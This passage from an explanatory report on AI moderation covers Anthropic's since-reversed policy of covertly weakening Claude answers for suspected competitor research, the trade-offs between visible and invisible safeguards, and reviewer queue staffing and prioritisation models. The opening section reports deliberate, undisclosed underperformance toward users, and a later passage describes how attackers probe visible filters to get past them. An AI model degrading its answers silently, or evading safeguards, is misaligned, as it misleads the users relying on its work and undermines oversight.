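Willison (2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or fine-tuning a small number of its parameters. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In a service with 1,000,000 conversations a day, 0.03% would be about 300 conversations. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing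 models, and the company argued that enforcing the ban this way would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

The policy was public, but users could not tell whether it had affected a particular answer. Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects several of their complaints. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access to a leading model without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, worried about people who develop AI for research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* adds that researchers feared they had paid for work the model had not done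 properly.

A notice could not address the objection raised by Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai. He wrote that Anthropic would still use its own best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the technology would advance anyway and power would become more concentrated.

On 10 June Anthropic apologised and announced that it would make the safeguard visible, and the next day it revised its *System Card* (2026) to match. Flagged requests in the apps now went openly to Opus 4.8. On the API they failed with a stated reason, unless developers had chosen an automatic retry on another model. The restriction remained, and although Willison welcomed the notice, he wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

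### Whether notices help attackers

In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic gave a practical reason for keeping a safeguard invisible to users. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

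An attacker who sees each refusal can probe the filter by changing one phrase at a time until a version gets through. If the model just gives a poor answer, the attacker cannot easily tell whether the filter acted or the model did badly. A visible filter therefore needs a wider safety margin to withstand probing. Making a filter harder to evade can also increase false positives. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

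When a filter silently weakens answers, users cannot report its errors because they do not see them. Only the operator can then check a claim of "very few false positives", and its staff may not know what a request was for. A developer who gets a deliberately weak answer might blame the question or build on bad code. Silence also gives everyone who asks about the subject a reason to distrust a poor answer, even though the filter never affected the great majority of them. A determined attacker can still compare the answer with another model's. For a paid tool that people rely on in their work, these drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefit of a narrower filter.

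An operator can tell users that they were blocked and still make the filter harder to probe. It can name the rule but leave out the score and the phrase that triggered the filter, or charge for attempts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* originally promised developers that a request refused before any output would be free. By September 2026, Anthropic was charging for such refusals in three categories, including biology and frontier AI development, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Because customers refused by mistake are also charged, it chose categories where it had measured few false positives.

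### What a useful notice contains

A user needs to know what the system did, which rule it applied, what to do next and, if the case is in a queue, when to expect a decision. The novelist might get a notice that an automated filter has paused the letter under the rule on threats, that a person should check it by six o'clock, and that the novelist can add context now.

Anthropic's API gives developers some of this information. A refusal normally comes with a category, such as cybersecurity, and a short explanation, but both fields are empty if the refusal fits no named category. If another model takes over, the response identifies that model and marks where the switch happened. The Cursor user received a notice that identified the restricted subject and included the advice "Try a less sensitive prompt," which is little help to someone whose job is security.

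In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act sets a minimum for hosting services, which store content for their users. They must send a statement of reasons when they restrict content or an account because they consider the content illegal or against their terms. The duty covers reduced visibility and suspensions as well as removals, and the statement is due by the date the restriction begins. It must include:

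- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and how long it lasts;
- the facts behind the decision, including whether it followed a report or the service's own checks;
- whether the service used automated means to find the content or to make the decision;
- the law or contract term that the service relies on, and why the content breaks it;
- how the user can challenge the decision, through the service's complaints system, an out-of-court body or a court.

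A service that quietly limits a post's reach until a reviewer is free therefore risks breaking the law. The duty does not apply if the service has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial material. The second exception covers many spammers, who would otherwise learn from each notice how to get past the filter. Article 17 may not apply to a chatbot that refuses to write something, because the article concerns content that users provide. It would cover the novelist's chapter on a publishing site, but perhaps not the letter that the chatbot declined to draft.

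## How many reviewers are needed

An operator largely fixes the amount of review work when it decides which flags go to a person. How long cases wait then depends on how many reviewers are on duty. A small change in staffing can make a large difference, and in the running example one extra person cuts the average wait by more than two-thirds. Most of the methods below come from call centres, which have dealt with the same problem for a century.

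### Workload

The workload is the number of cases multiplied by the average handle time. If reviewers read every flag in the running example and take 4 minutes over each, the 5,895 cases make 23,580 minutes of work, or 393 hours a day. Spread over 24 hours, that would keep 16.4 people busy without a pause. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), in *Telephone Call Centers*, call this figure the offered load. The number of people on duty has to be higher than the load, or the queue will keep growing.

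With 16 people on duty, each finishing 15 cases an hour, the team can close 5,760 cases a day. That is 135 fewer than arrive, so the backlog grows and the wait lengthens by about 34 minutes each day. After a month, a new case waits about 17 hours.

The case count and the handle time are both easy to underestimate. If reviews take 4.5 minutes instead of 4, the load is 18.4 people, and a team of 18 falls behind. The case count also has to include appeals, second opinions and duplicate reports of the same post. Handle time can change when the operator changes which cases it sends to reviewers. The middle-tier language model described earlier would pass only 1,179 cases a day to people, a load of 3.3 people at 4 minutes each. But those would be the hard cases, and at 8 minutes each the load would be 6.6 people.

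### Little's law

Little's law, named after John Little, links the number of cases in a system to the time they spend there:

average number of cases = arrival rate × average time in the system

Little's law holds whatever order reviewers work in and however much handle times vary, as long as the queue is not steadily growing or shrinking. In the running example, about 4.1 cases arrive per minute. If they wait 5.3 minutes on average, the average queue depth is 4.1 × 5.3, or about 22 cases. Adding the 4 minutes of handling gives an average turnaround time of 9.3 minutes and about 38 open cases, of which 16 are already with a reviewer.

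An operator can also use Little's law to convert between average turnaround and the number of open cases. An average turnaround of six hours means about 1,470 open cases at any time, and 3,000 open cases mean an average turnaround of about 12 hours. The law cannot predict the wait from the number of reviewers.

### The average wait

A team of 17 has enough time for a load of 16.4, but cases still wait because they arrive unevenly. Ten may come in one minute and none in the next, and reviewers cannot use the idle minute to work on cases that have not arrived. The Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, estimates the effect. Let *R* be the load, *N* the number of people on duty and *t* the average handle time. First calculate

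*A* = (*R*ᴺ ÷ *N*!) × *N* ÷ (*N* − *R*)

and *S*, the sum of *R*ᵏ ÷ *k*! for every whole number *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. Then

chance that a case has to wait = *A* ÷ (*S* + *A*)

average wait = chance of waiting × *t* ÷ (*N* − *R*)

The average covers all cases, including those that a reviewer takes at once. For the running example, the formula gives:

| On duty | Utilisation | Cases that wait | Average wait | Average queue depth |
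|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | All, once a backlog forms | Grows without end | Grows by 135 a day |
| 17 | 96% | 83% | 5.3 minutes | 22 |
| 18 | 91% | 61% | 1.5 minutes | 6 |
| 19 | 86% | 43% | 39 seconds | 3 |
| 20 | 82% | 30% | 20 seconds | 1 |

The first extra reviewers shorten the wait most. The wait depends on the spare capacity, *N* − *R*, which rises from 0.6 with 17 reviewers to 1.6 with 18. The share of long waits falls even faster than the average wait. About 8% of cases wait longer than 15 minutes with 17 reviewers on duty, but only about 0.1% do with 18. Adding reviewers cannot bring the average turnaround below the 4 minutes of handling.

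Gans and colleagues list the formula's assumptions. Cases arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate. Handle times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. Reviewers take cases in order of arrival, no case leaves the queue unreviewed, and conditions stay the same long enough for the queue to settle.

Some of the formula's assumptions suit review queues better than call centres, because flagged posts stay in the queue while callers may hang up. Others fit badly. Cases do not arrive independently, since one viral post can bring hundreds of reports within an hour. Handle times can also vary more than the formula assumes. If nine cases in ten take 2 minutes and the tenth takes 22, the average is still 4 minutes, but by a standard approximation the average wait with 17 reviewers on duty rises from 5.3 to about 8.6 minutes.

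The load forecast matters at least as much. Koole and Li (2021), in *A practice-oriented overview of call center workforce planning*, describe an average error of 5% as the gold standard for call-centre forecasts and say that errors are often much larger. If flags come in 5% above forecast, the average wait with 18 reviewers on duty rises from 1.5 to 3.9 minutes. At 10% above forecast, the load just exceeds what 18 reviewers can handle, and a backlog starts to build. Koole and Li also warn that a centre that staffs exactly to its target will miss it on about half of all days, because the formula predicts an average. They add that short unscheduled breaks are another cause of error and greatly affect real waiting times.

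### Why small teams need more slack

A simpler rule gives nearly the same answer as Erlang C without the long sum. van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, write it as

*N* = *R* + β√*R*

where the operator chooses β according to how many cases it will allow to wait. In a large team, about half of the cases wait if β is 0.5, and 22% if β is 1. The square root of 16.4 is about 4, so the running example needs 18.4 people for the first target and 20.4 for the second. The mathematics behind the rule assumes very large teams, but *Refining Square-Root Safety Staffing by Expanding Erlang C* gives theoretical support for using it with moderate-sized ones. In the running example, Erlang C puts the share of waiting cases at 30% with 20 people, somewhat above the rule's estimate.

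The square root comes from how random variation adds up. If an operator merges two equal and independent queues, the work doubles but its random variation grows only by a factor of about 1.4, because a busy spell in one queue often coincides with a quiet spell in the other. A larger team therefore needs more spare reviewers in total but fewer relative to its load. With β at 1, a load of 4 needs 6 reviewers (50% slack), a load of 100 needs 110 (10%), and a load of 400 needs 420 (5%).

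Review teams lose this advantage when they split by language or subject. Suppose the flags in the running example come equally in five languages and each reviewer reads only one. Each language then has a load of 3.3:

| On duty per language | Total on duty | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 3.5 minutes |
| 5 | 25 | 43 seconds |
| 6 | 30 | 12 seconds |

Twenty reviewers who could all read every language would keep the average wait to 20 seconds. If they are split into five language groups, the same cases wait ten times as long, because a reviewer who reads Polish may sit idle while Turkish cases pile up. The operator then needs thirty reviewers to get the average wait below 20 seconds.

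Rare languages are even harder to staff efficiently. If one flag in a hundred is in Icelandic, those cases number 59 a day and take about four hours to review. To have an Icelandic reader always available, the operator must staff a post 24 hours a day, and whoever is on duty will be busy 16% of the time. The operator may do better to collect these cases for one daily shift and choose a provisional action that does little harm overnight.

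An operator can recover much of the loss without training every reviewer in every skill. Koole and Li cite research on call centres in which a mix of 80% specialists and 20% fully flexible staff worked surprisingly well in many situations. Another study found that giving each person one or two skills gives much of the benefit, provided the overlaps connect all the skills. For example, a reviewer who reads Polish and Turkish can help with whichever queue is longer, and one who reads Turkish and Arabic connects the Arabic queue to the other two. Few people read five languages, so this second arrangement may be easier to hire for. Flexible staff can also cover for sick colleagues, which matters more in a team of four than in a team of forty.

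### From people on duty to people employed

Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour contracts, before allowing for breaks or holidays. Call centres use the term "shrinkage" for the time when employees are unavailable for calls, in which Koole and Li include holidays, illness, meetings and paid breaks. For reviewers, shrinkage also covers training on new rules and time away from disturbing material.

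The following figures are assumptions that an operator should replace with its own records. A 40-hour contract pays for 2,080 hours a year. Holidays and illness take six weeks, leaving 1,840 hours. Breaks, training, meetings and wellbeing time take a quarter of those, leaving 1,380 hours available for cases. Keeping 18 people on duty all year takes 18 × 8,760 = 157,680 hours, so the operator must employ 115 people. It would need 108 to keep 17 on duty and 127 to keep 20. Reducing the average wait from 5.3 to 1.5 minutes therefore requires about seven more employees. With the five separate languages, keeping 30 people on duty would require 191 employees.

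Gans and colleagues give a similar example of a call centre with enough calls to keep 95 people busy. It has 100 people on the phones at any time but employs 200, because each spends only half the day on them. People on the phones are busy 95% of the time, which would be hard to sustain for a whole working day. A utilisation figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether breaks and training count as available time.

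The example so far assumes that flags arrive at a constant rate. If two-thirds of them arrive in the twelve daytime hours, the load is 21.8 by day and 10.9 at night. A constant team of 18 would build up a backlog of about 690 cases each day and need half the night to clear it, and cases flagged in the evening would wait about two and a half hours. With 24 people by day and 12 at night, the operator pays for the same number of hours, and the average wait is about 1 minute by day and 2.5 minutes at night. Planners repeat the calculation for each half-hour or hour, then look for the cheapest set of shifts that provides enough reviewers in every period. Because people work whole shifts, some periods have more reviewers than necessary.

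A slower response target makes planning much easier. Koole and Li point out that when customers can wait hours or days for a reply, as with email, a centre can handle busy periods through flexible scheduling instead of keeping spare people on duty. A review team with a one-day target could work only in the daytime and save night pay. It would still need at least 104 employees to handle 393 hours of work a day, plus a few more to catch up after busy days. At this scale, a fast response takes about 10% more people than a slow one, so most of the cost is in the reviewing itself.

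The operator also has to hire reviewers before they are needed. In the call centres that Gans and colleagues describe, more than half the staff often leave within a year, and hiring and training a replacement takes two or three months, sometimes much longer. If reviewers left at 50% a year, a team of 115 would lose about 14 people in the three months before a new recruit could start. The operator would have to start hiring about five people every month to keep the team the same size.

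### Facebook's simulator

Facebook found such formulas too simple for its own queues and built a simulator, QUEST. Makhijani and colleagues give an example from 2021 or earlier. Reviewers in Texas handled one queue, while reviewers in India and the Philippines handled two others. Planners considered moving one of those two queues to Texas, for instance because of time zones, and ran the change in the simulator first:

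| | Reviewer hours | Hours of work | Utilisation | Average turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,660 | 1,601 | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
| After moving the queue | 1,660 | 1,653 | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

The work grew by only 3%, but the average turnaround rose from about 3 minutes to 22 because spare time fell from 59 hours to 7. In the Erlang C formula, the wait varies inversely with spare capacity when reviewers are nearly always busy. A manager who looked only at utilisation might have mistaken the change for a small gain in efficiency.

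The formula can explain this example afterwards, but Makhijani and colleagues say why they could not rely on it or related results. At Facebook, the number of arriving cases and the speed of review changed over time, and the number of reviewers did not always match the work. Many reviewers could serve several queues, so a change to one queue affected others. Cases also moved between queues, or paused and reopened later.

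The harm from waiting was also hard to express as a formula. Standard results on the best order for handling cases assume that the harm from delay is known when a case arrives and rises ever faster as the case waits. But the harm from a post depends on how many people will see it and how serious the violation is, and views can surge and then fall. Researchers still treat this as an open problem. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) models the harm from leaving a post in the queue as proportional to its future views, which are uncertain.

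QUEST instead replays past cases with their actual arrival times, handle times and views, using records of when each reviewer logged in and which queues that person could work on. Each simulated reviewer repeatedly takes the most important case available (the next section covers how Facebook ranked cases). Planners then change one thing, such as the number of reviewers or their skills, and compare queue depth, utilisation and turnaround. To test higher demand, they resample the old cases until they have the volume they want. They can also add a single block of work, such as 200 hours of extra cases, and see how the queue recovers.

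A live experiment would be less reliable than a simulation, because reviewers in the test group also work on queues in the comparison group. It would also be hard to undo, since hiring and training take months. But a simulation needs good records. Facebook had difficulty measuring productive time and estimated inactivity from periods without mouse or keyboard use. This method may count a reviewer watching a long video as idle. Past handle times may also mislead if reviewers hurry when the queue is long. Koole and Li cite studies in which call-centre staff sped up at busy times.

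A service with one language and one queue can start with Erlang C and a spreadsheet. Once reviewers share several queues, simulation is nearly the only choice. Koole and Li found no exact formula for teams with overlapping skills.

### Surges

An election, a war or a coordinated reporting campaign can double the number of flags overnight. If the running example had twice as many flags for one day, the backlog and the recovery would depend on the normal team:

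| Normally on duty | Backlog after the day | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5,670 cases | 25 days |
| 18 | 5,310 cases | 9 days |
| 20 | 4,590 cases | 3.5 days |

The teams end the surge with similar backlogs but very different amounts of spare capacity. A team of 17 can close only 225 more cases a day than arrive. Adding ten people to the team of 18 after the surge would clear its backlog in about 30 hours.

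Because demand is uncertain, many services set a base team weeks ahead and add surge staff, through overtime or temporary workers, shortly before a busy shift. *Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing* studies this arrangement in hospitals. *Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate* (Yang and Shen, 2026) gives a rule for sizing the base team. An extra base post costs money every day, while a surge worker costs more but only on the days that need one. If surge staff cost 1.5 times as much as base staff, an extra base post saves money only if the operator would otherwise need a surge worker on more than two days in three (1 ÷ 1.5). The base team should then cover the load on only about a third of days. If surge staff cost three times as much, it should cover the load on about two-thirds of days. The rule also adds a square-root margin for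 random variation within the shift.

In the running example, suppose the daily load averages 16.4 with a standard deviation of 15%, and the operator uses the same margin that gave 18 people for an average day. The base team should then be about 17 people if surge staff cost 1.5 times as much as base staff, and about 19 if they cost three times as much. On a day with 20% more flags than usual, the operator needs about 21 people under the rule, and so calls in four extra if the base team is 17 or two if it is 19.

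Yang and Shen found that simulation could do better than the rule. Their method prepares a table in advance, so a manager only has to look up the number of surge staff for each shift and range of expected demand. In a case study based on hospital data, the method cut costs by about 8% to 13% compared with a leading existing method. They optimistically assume that the manager knows the true arrival rate just before the shift. Hu, Chan and colleagues reported in *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* that the average forecast error in a trial at a large emergency department was 13.4% at the base stage and still 12.1% at the surge stage.

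The trial nevertheless reduced staffing costs by $162 an hour without slowing the flow of patients. Having one nurse fewer than the model recommended added about two minutes to the wait. The researchers compared the periods before and after the change, so something else may have caused part of the saving.

Waiting until the queue is long to call in more reviewers makes the shortage worse, because they take time to arrive. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) simulated a surge in an intensive care unit where additional nurses arrived two hours after the request. Over the 24 hours shown, a policy that reacted to shortages left the unit 35 nurse-hours short, compared with 24 nurse-hours for one that acted on predicted risk. Review teams can likewise add staff before elections and product launches, but not before an unexpected attack.

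Surge reviewers also need to know the rules. Yang and Shen assume that surge staff work as fast and as well as base staff, but someone who starts on the day of an attack will be slower and do worse work. Surge reviewers can be trained reviewers from other queues, former reviewers, or staff from outside firms that practise on real cases in quiet periods. Existing staff can also postpone meetings and training for a day or two, which does little harm at first but cannot continue for long.

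Operators cause some surges themselves. If a new classifier in the running example wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations instead of 0.5%, the number of flags would rise from 5,895 to 10,890 a day, and the load from 16.4 to 30.3 people. An engineer can change a threshold in an afternoon, but the extra reviewers may take three months to hire and train. The people who set thresholds should therefore have to check the expected number of flags with staffing planners before making a change.

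## Which case comes first, and what to do when the queue is full

When more cases are waiting than reviewers can handle, the operator has to decide which to take first. If the backlog lasts, the operator also has to decide which cases to leave to the AI.

### Orders of work

The simplest order is first come, first served. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 volunteer moderators on Reddit, where each community's moderators share a queue of reported and filtered posts. Of the 106 who used the queue, 56 worked through it in sequence at least some of the time. Some took the oldest cases first because that seemed fairer, while others took the newest first to deal with ongoing arguments. Several began with posts that a filter had removed, to restore the harmless ones quickly. Others began with users' reports, which they thought more likely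 to reflect real trouble.

Large platforms tend to rank cases by formula. According to *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, LinkedIn has ranked posts by their chance of breaking a rule, and Meta has multiplied that chance by the post's recent views. A third formula uses predicted future views instead of recent ones.

Makhijani and colleagues also account for reviewers' time by measuring the harm a review prevents relative to the effort it takes. Suppose that reviewing a video takes 20 minutes and prevents 30 units of harm, while reviewing a comment takes 2 minutes and prevents 6. In the time it takes to review the video, a reviewer could handle ten such comments and prevent 60 units of harm.

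Each order makes different people wait:

| Order | Who waits longest |
|---|---|
| Oldest first | Everyone waits about equally, including people in urgent cases |
| Newest first | People whose cases arrived just before a busy period |
| Most severe or most likely violation first | Users with minor or probably harmless content |
| Most expected views first | People in cases with a small audience, such as the target of a private threat |
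| Most harm prevented per minute first | People in cases that take long to review, such as long videos |

Ranking by views especially hurts users whose posts were wrongly blocked. A blocked post gets no views, so a formula that multiplies by recent views puts it last. Ranking by the chance of a violation also hurts these users, because the blocked posts most likely to be harmless rank lowest.

The operator can rank published and held posts together by the expected harm per hour of waiting, divided by the minutes a review takes. For a published post, the expected harm per hour is the chance of a violation times the harm it would do in an hour. For a held post, it is the chance that the post is harmless times the value it would lose in an hour. Suppose a published post has a 30% chance of being a violation and would then do 4 units of harm an hour, for an expected harm of 1.2 units an hour.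 A held post has an 85% chance of being harmless and would then lose 1 unit an hour, for an expected harm of 0.85. If the published post takes 4 minutes to review and the held one takes 2, the held post should go first because its priority is 0.43, compared with 0.30 for the published post.

### Adding waiting time to the priority

If urgent cases keep arriving, a case with a low rank may never reach a reviewer. Makhijani and colleagues describe a formula that raises a case's priority as it waits:

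priority = chance of escalation + α × commit(*t*)

A classifier estimates the chance that the case will need escalation. The commit term grows with the case's time in the queue, *t*, and α determines how much that time counts. The formula was meant for queues where urgent reports need a very fast answer but every case has a deadline.

Suppose commit(*t*) rises steadily from 0 on arrival to 1 at a 24-hour deadline. One case has just arrived with a 60% chance of escalation, and another has waited 12 hours with a 10% chance. If α is 0.5, the new case scores 0.60 and the old one 0.35, so the new case goes first. If α is 2, the old case scores 1.10 and goes first. Waiting time has no effect when α is 0, and when α is very large, cases are reviewed in nearly oldest-first order.

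In Facebook's simulations, a higher α meant that fewer cases missed the deadline but escalated cases took longer. Planners could plot both results for many values of α and choose a compromise. They used the same method to decide how much to favour certain subjects in a queue ranked by predicted views. Multiplying the priority of posts about civic matters, health and COVID by up to 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of those subjects, and only modestly reduced the share of all widely seen posts that reviewers covered.

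### Starvation and percentage shares

The same problem arises between queues that share reviewers. Suppose a team can close 100 cases an hour. Queue A receives 95 an hour, queue B receives 20, and reviewers take a case from B only when A is empty. B then gets five reviews an hour, and its backlog grows by 360 cases a day. If A's arrivals rise to 100, B gets no reviews, a condition called starvation.

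Percentage shares prevent one queue from taking all the reviews. When queues A and B both have cases waiting, the system picks one at random with fixed odds, such as 90 to 10, and the reviewer gets the most important case in that queue. B now gets ten reviews an hour, however many cases are waiting in A. But 115 cases still arrive each hour for 100 reviews, so A falls behind by five an hour and B by ten.

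Makhijani and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation of 51 queues in three groups, A, B and C. Most of the valuable cases were in A and C. Under strict ranking, reviewers worked through A, then B, then C. Under percentage shares, A and C together received 60% of the reviews and B received 40%. With few reviewers, strict ranking prevented more harm because nearly all the reviews went to A. With more reviewers, percentage shares did better, because reviewers reached the valuable cases in C sooner. A's cases always moved faster under strict ranking as capacity grew, so a group with legal deadlines may still need it.

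### Waiting to see which posts spread

Delaying a review sometimes helps. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* gives an example in which one text post and one video arrive every hour, and a reviewer can check only one post an hour. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm an hour for five hours. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first hour. After that, half the videos do no further harm, and the other half spread and do 6 units an hour for four hours.

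A new video has a higher current harm than a new text (3 against 2) and a higher expected total (15 against 10). Both standard rankings therefore put the video first every time, and every text does its full harm of 10. It is better to leave each new video for an hour and review it only if it spreads. The wait allows 3 units of harm per video but frees half of the hours for new texts, so the average harm falls from 10 units an hour to 8.

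The researchers turned this idea into a practical ranking that adds recent views to a capped prediction of future views, then multiplies the total by the chance of a violation. The cap stops a post that is very unlikely to be a violation from reaching the top just because it might go viral. They tested the ranking in simulations that used real YouTube viewing figures and invented chances of a violation, with reviewers able to see only 1% to 20% of the queue. It reduced views of violating content by at least 3.6% compared with the existing rankings, or matched their results with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours.

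### Putting a price on reviewer time

When cases arrive faster than reviewers can close them, changing the order of work cannot clear the queue. The operator has to admit fewer cases, and can choose which ones by adding a congestion price to the wage cost of each review. The congestion price accounts for the other case that a review delays or displaces when reviewers are busy.

With the costs used earlier (20 for a missed violation, 4 for a wrong block and 1 for a review), the review band runs from 5% to 75%. Suppose the 5,895 daily flags in the running example fall into five groups:

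| Chance of a violation | Flags a day | Best automatic choice | Harm prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,400 | Allow | 0.8 |
| 8% | 1,600 | Allow | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1,100 | Block | 3.2 |
| 40% | 500 | Block | 2.4 |
| 87% | 295 | Block | 0.5 |

The three middle groups are in the band, so reviewers would get 3,200 cases a day. A congestion price of 1 doubles the cost of a review, narrows the band to between 10% and 50%, and leaves 1,600 cases. A price of 2 narrows it to between 15% and 25% and leaves 1,100. The operator raises the price until the cases fit and lowers it when the queue shortens. Decisions that always need a person, such as permanent bans, stay outside this system, and reviewers handle them first.

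Other designs also limit admission. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* raises the error rate that the system tolerates until the number of uncertain cases fits the review budget. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a hard cap on review time, for example 100 hours a week for all examiners together, with cases taken in order of entry. The cap protects the reviewers but does nothing to stop the backlog growing, so that design also has to regulate admission, much as a congestion charge limits traffic. (A later section describes a bank that capped its alerts.)

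### What gives way

Many services use cruder methods. They block more cases automatically, allow more automatically, or keep admitting cases and let some expire. Suppose illness leaves the running example with only enough reviewers for 1,100 cases a day. If reviewers make no mistakes and the wait itself does no harm, the results for one day are:

| Response to the shortage | Violations missed | Users wrongly blocked | Total harm |
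|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (3,200 reviews) | 96 | 39 | 2,100 |
| Congestion price | 224 | 339 | 5,800 |
| Allow more automatically | 324 | 39 | 6,600 |
| Let cases expire, then make the best automatic choice for each | 180 | 813 | 6,900 |
| Block more automatically | 96 | 1,679 | 8,600 |
| Let cases expire and block them all | 96 | 1,779 | 9,000 |
| Let cases expire and allow them all | 456 | 39 | 9,300 |

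The congestion price does the least harm because it reserves reviewers for the cases where a review prevents the most harm. Letting cases expire wastes many reviews, because reviewers see whichever cases they reach before the deadline, regardless of how much harm a review would prevent.

The best response for each group depends on the operator's estimates of harm. If the operator rated the harm of a wrong block at 1 instead of 4, blocking more would look much better. Blocking more is also tempting because a missed violation can end up in the news, while 1,600 wrongly blocked users mostly complain one by one, if at all.

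### How BACID decides which cases to admit

An operator could adjust the congestion price by hand, but Lykouris and Weng designed an algorithm that adjusts it based on the length of the queue. They call it BACID, short for "balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay".

In their model, time passes in short periods. Each new post belongs to a type, such as videos with certain features. The machine can see the type and knows how harmful such posts are on average, but only a reviewer can tell whether this particular post is harmful. The machine first keeps or removes the post according to the average for its type. It then admits the post to the review queue if

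β × *r* × ℓ ≥ *Q*

Here *r* is the expected loss per period if the machine's choice stands, ℓ is the number of periods during which people will view the post, and *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The left side measures the loss a review could prevent, and the right side measures congestion. The constant β balances the two. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1 ÷ √(*K*ℓ_max), where *K* is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime of any type.

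With four types and a lifetime of 100 periods, β is 1/20. If the machine's choice loses 0.5 per period on one type, the left side is 2.5, so the algorithm admits a post of that type only while two or fewer are waiting. If it loses 2 per period on another type, the left side is 10, and the algorithm admits posts while ten or fewer are waiting. As the queue grows, a post needs a larger expected loss to be admitted. When a reviewer is free, BACID chooses the type with the most posts waiting, giving extra weight to types that are quick to review, and takes the oldest post of that type.

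Lykouris and Weng measure the algorithm's regret, its extra loss per period compared with an ideal planner. The planner knows the arrivals and staffing in advance, and every post it sends to review is checked immediately. If one post arrives each period and reviewers can check half of them, the planner sends half to review. A system that sends none loses twice as much as the planner. Sending every post is eventually just as bad as sending none, because the queue grows until reviewers reach each post only after people have stopped viewing it.

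Under both simple policies, regret can grow in proportion to how long posts stay in view. BACID's regret grows at most with the square root of that time, so quadrupling the time only doubles the limit on regret. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no fixed rule based on queue length can improve on this square-root growth in every situation.

A simulation tested BACID over 500,000 periods with two types of post. Staffing alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for 1,000, which was enough to review about 63% of the posts. BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while five policies that ignored the queue did much worse. One of these was given the arrival rates and staffing for each period, so it admitted the right number of posts on average, but it could not adjust when chance made the queue longer.

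### Why one place is reserved for labels

BACID takes as input how harmful each type of post is. A learning version has to estimate this from reviews. An obvious approach is to assume that reviewing types with few labels is highly valuable, so that the algorithm sends more of those posts to reviewers until its estimates improve.

Lykouris and Weng show how this can fail. In their simulation, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos were harmful, but people viewed texts for 10,000 periods and videos for only 1,000. Reviewing texts was more beneficial, so the text queue was always longer, and reviewers always chose from it. They reviewed no videos in 100,000 periods, so the machine never learned that nearly all videos were harmful and left every one up.

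The solution was a separate queue that holds one post, which reviewers check first. A post can enter only if the machine's estimates are still too uncertain to show whether posts of its type are harmful on average. A few reviews of videos resolve that uncertainty, and the machine then removes videos without human review. Limiting the queue to one post keeps labelling from crowding out other reviews, and the queue is empty more often as the machine learns.

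*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to language models that answer questions and can pass them to an expert. Its algorithm defers an answer if the chance that it is right is below a threshold, and lowers the threshold as the queue grows. In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. Experts finished a case in 35% of rounds. With these penalties, when the queue is empty, the algorithm should defer an answer only if it is less than about 69% likely to be right. When four cases are waiting, the threshold falls to about 35%.

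The algorithm learns these chances from the experts' answers. Until it has enough of them, it assumes the model is less accurate than the results so far suggest, so it defers more and learns faster. A version that used plain averages sometimes overestimated the model's accuracy early on, stopped deferring those answers and so never corrected the estimate. When experts could not keep up with every deferred question, the algorithm generally did far better than methods that did not account for the queue.

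### When reviewers make mistakes

Both algorithms assume that the reviewer is always right, and Lykouris and Weng list imperfect reviewers as an open question. In the earlier example, where 90% of posts bring a benefit of 5 and 10% do harm of 20, a perfect reviewer would prevent a loss of 2 per post. A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time causes an average loss of 0.65 per post, so a review prevents only 1.35. At an error rate of 31%, review causes a greater loss than keeping every post, but BACID would still admit these posts for review. The operator can correct the rule by replacing *r* with the loss that real reviewers prevent, after measuring their error rates on each type of post.

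Reviewers' accuracy may also fall as the queue grows. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI-generated work. When many tasks are waiting, every minute spent on one delays all the others, so it is rational for the team to check fewer tasks, and each one less carefully. But the errors it misses create extra work later. In a moderation queue, that work would be appeals and repeated reports.

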